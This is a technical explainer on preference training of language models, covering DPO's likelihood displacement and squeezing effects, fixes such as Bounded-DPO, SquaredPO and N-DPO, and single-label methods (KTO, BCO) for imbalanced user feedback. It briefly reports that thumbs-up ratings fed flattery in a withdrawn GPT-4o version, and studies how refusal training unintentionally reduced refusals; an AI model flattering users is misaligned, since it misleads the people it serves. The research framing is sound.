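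*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same imbalance for whole answers. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, a small change in the rejected answer's probability affects the loss four times as much as an equal change in the chosen one's. If the rejected answer's probability then falls to 0.01, the factor is forty. The loss approaches its minimum of zero as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer.

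Cho and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell, and that of the rejected answer fell faster. Their combined probability also fell, so the total probability of answers outside the data rose.

### How a preferred answer loses probability

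Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even though training has reduced the loss. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Outcome B shows that the loss permits displacement, but not why training would produce it. Displacement wouldn't happen with single-token answers if a model could adjust every logit independently. The DPO gradient would then raise the chosen token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave all others unchanged, so the chosen token would always become more probable.

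In a real model, the logits of different tokens are linked. The model summarises the text so far in a vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden state, and it has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state, calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which changes the logit of every token whose vector has a nonzero dot product with that difference.

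In the invented example below, training favours "No" over "Never". The difference between their vectors is (−1, 0), and the hidden state moves half that distance.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 1) | −1.5 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The first number in each vector represents how negative the word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so the training step that separates them moves the model away from negative words in general and makes "Yes" more likely. In a real model, the token vectors also change, which can offset the fall in the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues prove that the more the chosen token's vector aligns with the rejected token's, the less probability the chosen token gains, or the more it loses.

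They tested this by training three models, each on a single request with two one-token answers. The request asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every case they report.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
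| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The table shows the largest drop in probability during training, averaged over ten requests. In the last row, the displacement was severe but harmless because probability shifted to other spellings of the same answer. Displacement was catastrophic when the good and bad answers meant nearly the same thing.

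*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also relays an argument that some fall in the chosen answers' probability is inevitable. Developers often fine-tune a model to imitate the chosen answers before they start DPO. If the imitation is perfect, the model already gives those answers the highest possible average log-probability, and any further change must lower it. But real fine-tuning doesn't produce a perfect match. Razin and colleagues found the same falls in models without an imitation stage, and on some data the chosen answers became more likely, so the argument explains only part of the effect.

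### Why the model's favourite gains

The two answers in a pair share the same preceding text only up to the first token where they differ. After that point, training lowers the probability of each rejected token without raising the probability of a chosen token in the same context. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) works out where the lost probability goes.

The most probable alternative gains the most probability, as with the unlikelihood loss. The effect on the other alternatives depends on how likely the rejected token was initially. The table shows one large step, in which each logit moves by the full size of its gradient.

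| | Rejected token | Favourite | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely rejected token, before | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| After | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Likely rejected token, before | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| After | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Lowering the probability of a rejected token raises the probability of all the alternatives if the rejected token was likely to begin with. If it was already unlikely, there is almost no probability to redistribute, but the training update is still close to full strength. The most likely token then gains probability at the expense of the other alternatives, including good ones. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

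The effect should be strongest when the pairs come from a fixed collection written by other models or people, because the chatbot is unlikely to have produced such answers itself. Answers the chatbot has just generated tend to be more probable, which may be one reason DPO often works better on them.

Ren and Sutherland checked the theory on small models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less probable. To find out which tokens had become more probable, they measured the model's most probable next token at each point in the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90.

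*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 410 million parameters. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.9 and that of rejected ones by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. With β at 0.1, the difference between the two falls would reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.21, so training would appear to be going well if judged by the loss alone. A fall of 11.9 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, but if spread evenly over 100 tokens, it would make each token only about 11% less likely.

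The model's most likely answer isn't necessarily a good one. Ren and Sutherland suggest the effect could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training, a fault that unlikelihood training was meant to remove.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO for safety training on two chatbots that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and had each chatbot write two answers to every request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied, and used a reward model to break ties.

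The correct response to every request in the data was a refusal, so nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety. Yet Gemma went from refusing 80.5% of the training requests to refusing 54.8%, and Llama went from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on unseen requests.

The cause was pairs in which both answers were refusals or both were compliant. The chatbots were cautious to begin with, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. In those pairs, a refusal served as the negative example as well as the positive one, and the chatbot learned to distinguish between two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training shifted probability toward answers with the opposite meaning. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, refusal rates dropped as they had on the full data.

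This failure differs from an imbalance between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and adding more harmful requests of the same kind wouldn't correct it. Razin and colleagues also trained on SORRY-Bench's own human-labeled answers, which came from various models. With those answers, the preferred answers became more probable and the refusal rates did not collapse.

### Filtering out pairs that are too similar

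The remedy that follows from this analysis is to remove the offending pairs before training. To find them, Razin and colleagues devised the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It uses the hidden states that the model produces while reading each answer:

CHES = (sum of chosen hidden states) · (sum of rejected hidden states) − |sum of chosen hidden states|²

The dot is a dot product, and the bars mean a vector's length. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. If the chosen states add up to (3, 1) and the rejected ones to (2, 1), the score is 7 − 10, or −3.

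If the rejected answer were twice as long and its states added up to (4, 2), the score would be 14 − 10 = 4, even though the direction is the same. Pairs with a long rejected answer therefore tend to score high, so the researchers filtered with a version of the score that corrects for length.

To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the preferred answers rose in the lowest-scoring groups and fell in the rest, with a larger fall at each step up in score. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the final hidden states predicted the falls, so two answers can share few words and still cause displacement.

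In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rates. Adding an imitation term for the chosen answer also prevented the drop but raised the rates less. The filter discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. That cutoff suits a data set in which most pairs are ties, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for other data sets.

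### When displacement is harmless

Many successful chatbots have been trained with DPO, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following. A request such as "suggest a name for my cat" has many good answers, and the user loses nothing if the chosen one becomes less probable because an equally good one has become more probable.

The fall in the probability of good answers may also come from very few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed the log-probability of every token in the answers from their preference data. For most tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the change was between −2.5 and 2.5, but the log-probability of the worst token in an answer typically fell by about 10. One such fall makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities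 of the other tokens stay the same. This would explain how a model's writing can improve while the measured probability of good answers drops.

In mathematics, few answers to a problem are correct, so probability that leaves the chosen solution is likely to end up on a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points to several studies in which DPO worsened performance in mathematics and reasoning. Safety training has the same problem if probability moves from refusals to compliant answers. A fall in the chosen answer's log-probability is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, which for safety training means measuring the violation rate directly.

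### Supporting the chosen answer

The simplest fix is to add the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a weight α. SLiC included such a term from the start. With the added term, the chosen answer is pushed up with weight β × σ(−margin) + α, while the rejected answer is still pushed down with weight β × σ(−margin).

Cho and colleagues point out that with β at 0.1 and α at 1, both common values, the imitation part is 20 times as strong as the DPO part at the start of training, and that its share grows as the pair's weight shrinks. In their experiment with 100 passes over a small data set, the imitation part pushed the probability of the chosen answers towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference. A contour map of the loss showed that an α of 0.1 was too weak to correct DPO's fault, while an α of 10 was extreme.

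Keeping the chosen answers' probability steady doesn't prevent every side effect either. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an imitation term kept the chosen answers' implicit reward (β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's) within 0.08 of zero. The rejected answers' reward fell to −14.2, and the model still got worse at tasks the training had not targeted.

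A gentler method, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its level under the reference model. This usually stops the fall. But above that level the loss is the same as in plain DPO, and in a small artificial test by Cho and colleagues, the chosen answer hardly gained probability while some answers outside the data became more likely.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers before starting DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer improbable, so pushing them down squeezes the distribution less. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model beat the conventional one in 47% of comparisons before DPO, 65% after two passes of DPO and 69% after four. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47%, 52% and 60%. After six passes, the figures had fallen to 67% with ChatGPT and 54% with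 Claude. The method suits data in which the rejected answer is reasonable, but it would be hard to recommend where the rejected answer gives instructions for building a weapon.

### Limiting the push on the rejected answer

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

P_mix = λ × P(rejected) + (1 − λ) × P_ref(rejected)

With λ at 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.1, the mixture can't fall below 0.05. Reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero can improve the ratio in the loss by a factor of 2 at most, so any further improvement has to come from making the chosen answer more likely. The push on the rejected answer also fades as that answer becomes rare, much as it does in unlikelihood training. When the answer's probability is a hundredth of its reference value, the push is about 1% of what DPO would apply with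 the same pair weight.

The bound also limits how far the probability of the chosen answer can fall. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a data set of one pair, this probability can't fall below 1 − λ (here one half) times its reference value as long as the loss decreases at every step.

They compared the methods on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and on grade-school mathematics problems.

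| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics, 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with imitation term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first in every column, but it beat the runner-up by about one point or less, and each figure comes from a single training run.

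*Gradient-Gated DPO* is more selective. It weakens the push against a rejected answer only once that answer has become very improbable, on the grounds that the model can still learn from many rejected answers before then. *ACPO* (2026) applies an uneven constraint to models that process images as well as text. Under plain DPO, the probability of these models' chosen answers rose briefly and then declined. With the constraint, it stayed fairly steady, and training mainly pushed down the probability of the rejected answers.

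*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the same loss but changes the training algorithm. It attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where lowering the probability of bad answers makes errors grow quickly. It therefore uses an algorithm that favours flatter regions.

### Different penalties for leaving the reference model

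Other work from 2026 re-examines the derivation of DPO. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is an f-divergence. An f-divergence applies a function f to t, an answer's current probability divided by its reference probability, and averages the results over all answers. DPO's penalty uses f(t) = t log t, which is lowest when t is about 0.37.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show why that low point matters. The DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all possible answers or only the few that appear in the data for a request. If it covers only those few, nothing restrains the unseen answers. If an unseen answer then has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the best solution gives every answer in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its reference probability. They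 therefore require a function whose lowest point is at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to rule out displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, where t is an answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its reference probability. The function is lowest at t = 1. In effect, SquaredPO divides β by t for each answer, so β doubles for a chosen answer that has dropped to half its reference probability. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those the model wrote before this training.

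| Passes over the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but at 51% it was barely better than no training. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for their own method. Chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first pass kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

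Im and colleagues instead add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two answers where it was:

penalty = λ × (log [(P(chosen) + P(rejected)) / (P_ref(chosen) + P_ref(rejected))])²

They use average probabilities per token to treat long and short answers alike. In the earlier example, the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers was 0.7 under the reference model, and it rose to 0.8 in outcome A and fell to 0.2 in outcome B. If the answers are single tokens and λ is 1, the penalty is 0.02 for A and 1.57 for B, so the added term distinguishes two outcomes that DPO's loss treats as equal.

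The table compares this method, N-DPO, with the alternatives on three models. Chat quality is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. The figures in brackets show the percentage-point change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
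| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPO with imitation term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPOP | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

N-DPO had the best chat quality on all three models and harmed the other abilities less than DPO did. The imitation term and DPOP, which do most to protect the chosen answer, gave worse chat quality than plain DPO every time. Llama's drop to 4.1 with the imitation term is so large that unsuitable settings may have contributed.

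The same penalty was less reliable when Im and colleagues added it to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. On OLMo, it raised chat quality from 5.2 to 8.7, but the average change on the seven tests worsened from −0.7 to −4.8 points. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites a broader comparison by Li (2026), in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for the number of comparisons.

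## Training on separately labelled answers when one label is scarce

DPO needs two answers to the same request, but most chatbot users see only one. Their reactions can still serve as training data. Thanks or a thumbs-up makes the answer a positive example, and a complaint makes it a negative one. In practice, one label is much more common than the other.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched for such reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 chatbots. They annotated a sample of 300 conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback, 9 of them positive. The user repeated or rephrased the request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, corrected a mistake in 18, and pointed out a mistake without correcting it in 13. They then used a language model to search the whole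 collection and found 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 negative examples for every positive one. They find this unsurprising, since correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical benefit.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as negative. In the hand-labelled sample it is 1 positive to about 10 negatives, but about 1 to 3 (9 to 31) if only outright complaints count. The automatic labels are also noisy. Only 43% of the passages that the language model marked as feedback in the sample matched the human annotation, although the model never labelled praise as criticism or the reverse.

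Negative messages also outnumber positive ones in other data. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scored the mood of about 36,000 messages to a coding assistant and found that about 7% were negative and 1% positive. The assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons yielded far less data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that praise was rare in two collections of conversations, and that the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, so some users may be praising answers that a developer wouldn't want to reinforce. Thumbs-up ratings also probably contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

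### How KTO works

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains a model on single answers, each labelled good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO starts from the log-ratio that DPO also uses, and treats it as the answer's implied reward:

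r = log(P(answer) / P_ref(answer))

KTO compares this reward with a reference point, z₀, the average of the same log-ratio over the answers the model would currently write. Generating those answers would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ from the training data. It pairs each request in a small batch with the answer to a different request, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative.

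The difference between reward and reference point then goes through the logistic function σ, which gives the answer's value:

- value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))
- value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

The weights λ_D and λ_U (lambda) set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. As in DPO, β affects how far the model moves from the reference model. The loss for each answer is its weight minus its value, so training raises the log-ratios of desirable answers above the reference point and lowers those of undesirable answers below it.

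The reference point prevents the model from increasing a good answer's value by raising the probability of every answer. Suppose β is 0.1, λ_D is 1 and a good answer's log-ratio has risen to 12. If the mismatched answers' log-ratios are still zero, the good answer's value is σ(1.2), or 0.77. If they have also risen to 12, its value is 0.5, the same as before training.

The logistic function also makes the value level off at both ends. The table compares the push on a good answer under KTO with the push on a pair under DPO, with β at 0.1 and the weight at 1. It leaves out the factor β, which both pushes share. For DPO, the gap is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers.

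| Gap | Value under KTO | Push under KTO | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both largely ignore examples that the model has already learned. When the model is badly wrong about an example, DPO learns most strongly from it, while KTO almost ignores it. KTO's behaviour helps if the label is a mistake, as it often is in user feedback, but it can also make KTO ignore a correct example that is merely hard to learn. To reduce this risk, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. They expect DPO to work better than KTO on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

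The shape of the value function made a large difference in their experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback with standard KTO scored 52.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Removing the reference point lowered the score to 49.0. A value function that levels off only for well-learned examples, as in DPO, lowered it to 43.2, and one that never levels off lowered it to 6.1.

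### The balancing rule

With both weights at 1, the more common label has the greater effective weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad answers. For 1,000 good and 10,000 bad answers, the ratio is 0.1 if both weights are 1. Keeping λ_U at 1 and raising λ_D to 10 gives both classes an effective weight of 10,000. Raising λ_D to 15 gives the good answers 15,000 and the bad ones 10,000, the upper end of the range. A λ_D of 1 with a λ_U of 0.1 would balance the classes just as well, with a tenth of the total push.

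The researchers found this range by experiment. They suggest that it favours good answers because most benchmarks depend more on producing good outputs than on avoiding bad ones.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tested KTO on unbalanced data by randomly discarding increasing shares of the good answers before training Llama-7B. The most extreme run discarded 90% of them, leaving one good answer for every ten bad ones. It set λ_D, the weight on each good answer, to 13.33 and λ_U, the weight on each bad one, to 1, so the good answers' total weight was 1.33 times that of the bad ones. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO.

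This shows that KTO can cope with a severe shortage of good answers, but the shortage may still have reduced its quality. With complete data and no prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO already significantly outperformed DPO on Llama-7B, so it could have lost some quality and stayed ahead. The discarded answers were also chosen at random, so the remaining ones probably covered much the same subjects. Praise from real users is unlikely to be spread so evenly across subjects.

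Most of the bad answers in this experiment no longer had a good counterpart, which suggests that KTO doesn't depend on pairs. In a further test, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the pairs completely by training Mistral 7B on only one answer per request from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. This cut the training data by 72%. The model won 63.1% of comparisons against the dataset's own good answers, while KTO on all the answers won 65.2% and DPO won 60.0%. The margins of error are nearly 4 points each, so the ranges overlap.

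### How much the weight matters

Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied λ_D on UltraFeedback, with λ_U fixed at 1. They had split each preference pair into one good and one bad answer, so there were equal numbers of each, and λ_D equalled the ratio of effective weights, good to bad.

| λ_D | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
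| 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |
| DPO, for comparison | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |

Equal weights gave the best result on every test except programming, where the scores differ by only a few problems. The table best supports the lower end of the recommended range. A λ_D of 1.33, which is within the range, lowered the reasoning score by 7 points, compared with 2 points for 0.75, which is outside it. Doubling or halving the weight did more damage, though each harmed different abilities. Knowledge scores hardly changed at any setting.

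For tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters most, such as preventing toxic language, Ethayarajh and colleagues say the opposite weighting may work better, with λ_D × n_D smaller than λ_U × n_U. In the example with 1,000 good and 10,000 bad answers, a λ_D of 5 would give effective weights of 5,000 and 10,000. The paper reports no toxicity experiment to support this advice. The same 1-to-2 ratio produced the worst reasoning score in the table, so this weighting may substantially weaken reasoning. None of the four tests measures refusals, so a developer who followed the advice would have to measure the violation rate and the false refusal rate separately.

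### What extra weight cannot restore

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* and found a clear asymmetry. They used a version of KTO to train LLaDA, a diffusion language model, on a public set of about 13,500 labelled answers. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked answer and fills in its tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When trained on all the data, LLaDA beat the original model in 65.9% of comparisons.

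They then removed part of one class at a time and adjusted the weights to keep the effective weights of the two classes equal (λ_D × n_D = λ_U × n_U). Even with this adjustment, removing good answers hurt performance much more than removing bad ones.

This is compatible with the Llama-7B result, because a method can get a good deal worse and still beat a weaker one. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO with few good answers could still beat DPO, while Jindal and colleagues measured how far their method fell below its own best result.

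Reweighting restores the scarce class's total influence on training, but it can't restore the variety of the missing examples. Suppose that 10 of a data set's 10,000 good answers are about tenancy law. If the developer randomly discards 90% of the good answers, one on tenancy law will remain on average, and there is a 35% chance that none will. Setting λ_D to 10 does nothing for a subject with no good answers left. If one answer remains, it has the weight of ten, and the model may learn its particular wording or mistakes instead of what good answers on the subject have in common.

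A shortage of bad answers leaves similar gaps, but they probably matter less for general quality. The remaining good answers still show the model what to write, whereas a bad answer only rules out one response without specifying a better one. For safety, the gaps could matter more if the missing bad answers are the only examples of a particular harm. Jindal and colleagues measured general preference, so their result doesn't show whether this is the case.

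Extra weight also makes training less steady. Ethayarajh and colleagues used batches of 32 answers. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, a batch of that size would contain about three good answers on average, but about 5% of batches would contain none and would only push probabilities down. With batches of 8, the smallest size they recommend, that share rises to 47%, and each good answer in the remaining batches has ten times the normal weight.

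### Reweighting and resampling

The alternative to reweighting is resampling, which changes how often each class appears in training. A developer can repeat the scarce examples or discard some of the common ones. The table shows each method applied to 1,000 good and 10,000 bad answers.

| Method | Different good answers | Different bad answers | Effective weight, good to bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
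| Good answers weighted by 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 to 10,000 |
| Each good answer repeated 10 times | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 to 10,000 |
| Nine in ten bad answers discarded | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,000 |

Repeating good answers gives the same nominal balance as reweighting them, but spreads each answer's effect over ten separate updates. The model's probabilities change between updates, so the effect can weaken as the model learns the answer. Repetition also makes it less likely that a batch will contain no good answers, but it takes more computation. Discarding bad answers takes the least computation but reduces the variety of the larger class, and like the other methods it adds no new good answers.

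Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 8,448 answers that users had praised, then trained it further with KTO on both praised and criticised answers. They expected answers that users had called wrong to be the clearest negative examples, so they kept a sample of these and discarded the other criticised answers. Three automatic judges compared each version with the model before any of this training. The win rates were 70%, 72% and 78% after fine-tuning on praised answers, and 74%, 75% and 79% after KTO.

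The improvement is small, and some of it may come from the extra training instead of the negative examples. Choosing praised conversations also added little. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on random conversations instead, the judge that had given 78% gave 75%.

### When praise and complaints concern different requests

Balancing the number of labels doesn't help if the good and bad answers concern different subjects. A chatbot that writes well but programs badly will get praise mostly for its writing and complaints mostly for its code. Training could then make the chatbot less likely to write any code, including good code. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that addresses this problem.

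Binary classifier optimization (BCO) treats the labels as a classification task. It multiplies the log-ratio by β to get a reward, and training makes this reward high for good answers and low for bad ones:

- loss for a good answer = −log σ(reward − δ)
- loss for a bad answer = −log σ(δ − reward)

Jung and colleagues prove that, for a good and a bad answer to the same request, the sum of these two losses is always greater than the DPO loss. Reducing the sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, which helps explain why single labels can work almost as well as comparisons.

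The reference point δ (delta) brings the BCO loss, which is an upper bound on the DPO loss, closer to the DPO loss. If a good answer has a reward of 3 and a bad one a reward of 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO loss is 1.36 when δ is zero and 0.63 when δ is 2, halfway between the two rewards. BCO therefore sets δ midway between the average reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones.

To correct for differences in subject, BCO trains a small classifier to predict from the request alone whether the answer received a thumbs-up. It then multiplies the loss on each bad answer by

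P(thumbs-up | request) / P(thumbs-down | request)

In this invented example, users have given 1,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down ratings.

| Subject | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Weight on each bad answer | Effective weight of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 900 | 100 | 9 | 900 |
| Programming | 100 | 900 | 1/9 | 100 |

After the correction, the bad answers have the same mix of subjects as the good ones, so programming is no longer associated with bad answers in the data. But the 900 complaints about code, which show where the chatbot most needs to improve, then have only a small effect. The correction also adds no examples of good code; it only keeps their shortage from pushing the chatbot away from programming in general.

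Jung and colleagues tested this with good answers from one collection of tasks and bad answers from another, and varied the share of requests that had both. When only a quarter of requests had both, KTO left a small model worse at the tasks that supplied the bad answers than it was before training. BCO without the subject correction did the same, while full BCO improved the model. The declines resemble overcorrection because mostly negative examples from one class of tasks made the model worse at that whole class.

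The benefit was modest in a simulation of user ratings. The trained model's win rate against GPT-3.5 was 12.2% with plain classification, 13.8% with the shifted reference point, 14.8% with the subject correction and 16.2% with both. A later version of the paper, *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), tested the method on ratings of answers to real users' queries and also reported consistent improvements.

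### A reference point that drifts

Imbalance can also distort the reference point, and the weights λ_D and λ_U don't correct this. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard BCO averages the rewards of all the answers in a batch, so the reference point moves towards the more common class.

Suppose good answers have a reward of 1 and bad ones a reward of −1. Before any weighting, BCO's loss then pushes on each answer as follows.

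| Data and method | Reference point | Push on a good answer | Push on a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One good to ten bad, all averaged together | −0.82 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| One good to ten bad, each class averaged separately | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In the second row, good answers are far above the reference point, so they count as largely learned under the loss. Each bad answer receives more than three times the push of a good one, apart from any difference in how many there are of each. Setting λ_D to 10 would make the effective weights equal, but the total push from bad answers would still be three times that from good ones.

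Ma and colleagues solve this by keeping a separate running average for each class and placing the reference point midway between the two. KTO limits the drift by not letting its reference point fall below zero. Jindal and colleagues used the average of the whole batch, so drift may have made shortages more harmful in their experiment. But drift would have weakened whichever class was scarce, so it doesn't obviously explain why losing good answers was worse than losing bad ones.

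Ma and colleagues studied personalisation, using the user's own texts as positive examples and other people's texts as negative ones. Many of these negatives were good texts, so penalising them also penalised qualities that all users want. KTO and BCO both did worse than fine-tuning on the user's own texts alone, even with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. On review writing, for instance, word overlap with the user's real reviews was 0.319 for fine-tuning, 0.298 for KTO and 0.315 for BCO.

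Their own method, which estimates how much the two groups of texts have in common and subtracts that share from the negative loss, scored 0.353. When less than about half of the user's texts were available, using 1.5 negatives for each positive gave worse results than using equal numbers. With more of the user's texts, the extra negatives helped. The best ratio therefore depended on the absolute number of positives, which a rule based only on n_D/n_U can't capture. When there were few positives, using 1.5 negatives for each without separate averages made the method worse than fine-tuning without negatives.

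### Other work on imbalance

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) argues against treating good and bad answers symmetrically when their numbers or label quality differ. One of its methods adapts KTO's values to preference pairs and computes the reference point from the good answers alone. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) completely separates learning from good answers and learning from bad ones, so a developer can control the influence of each. It reports stable training even with negative examples alone.

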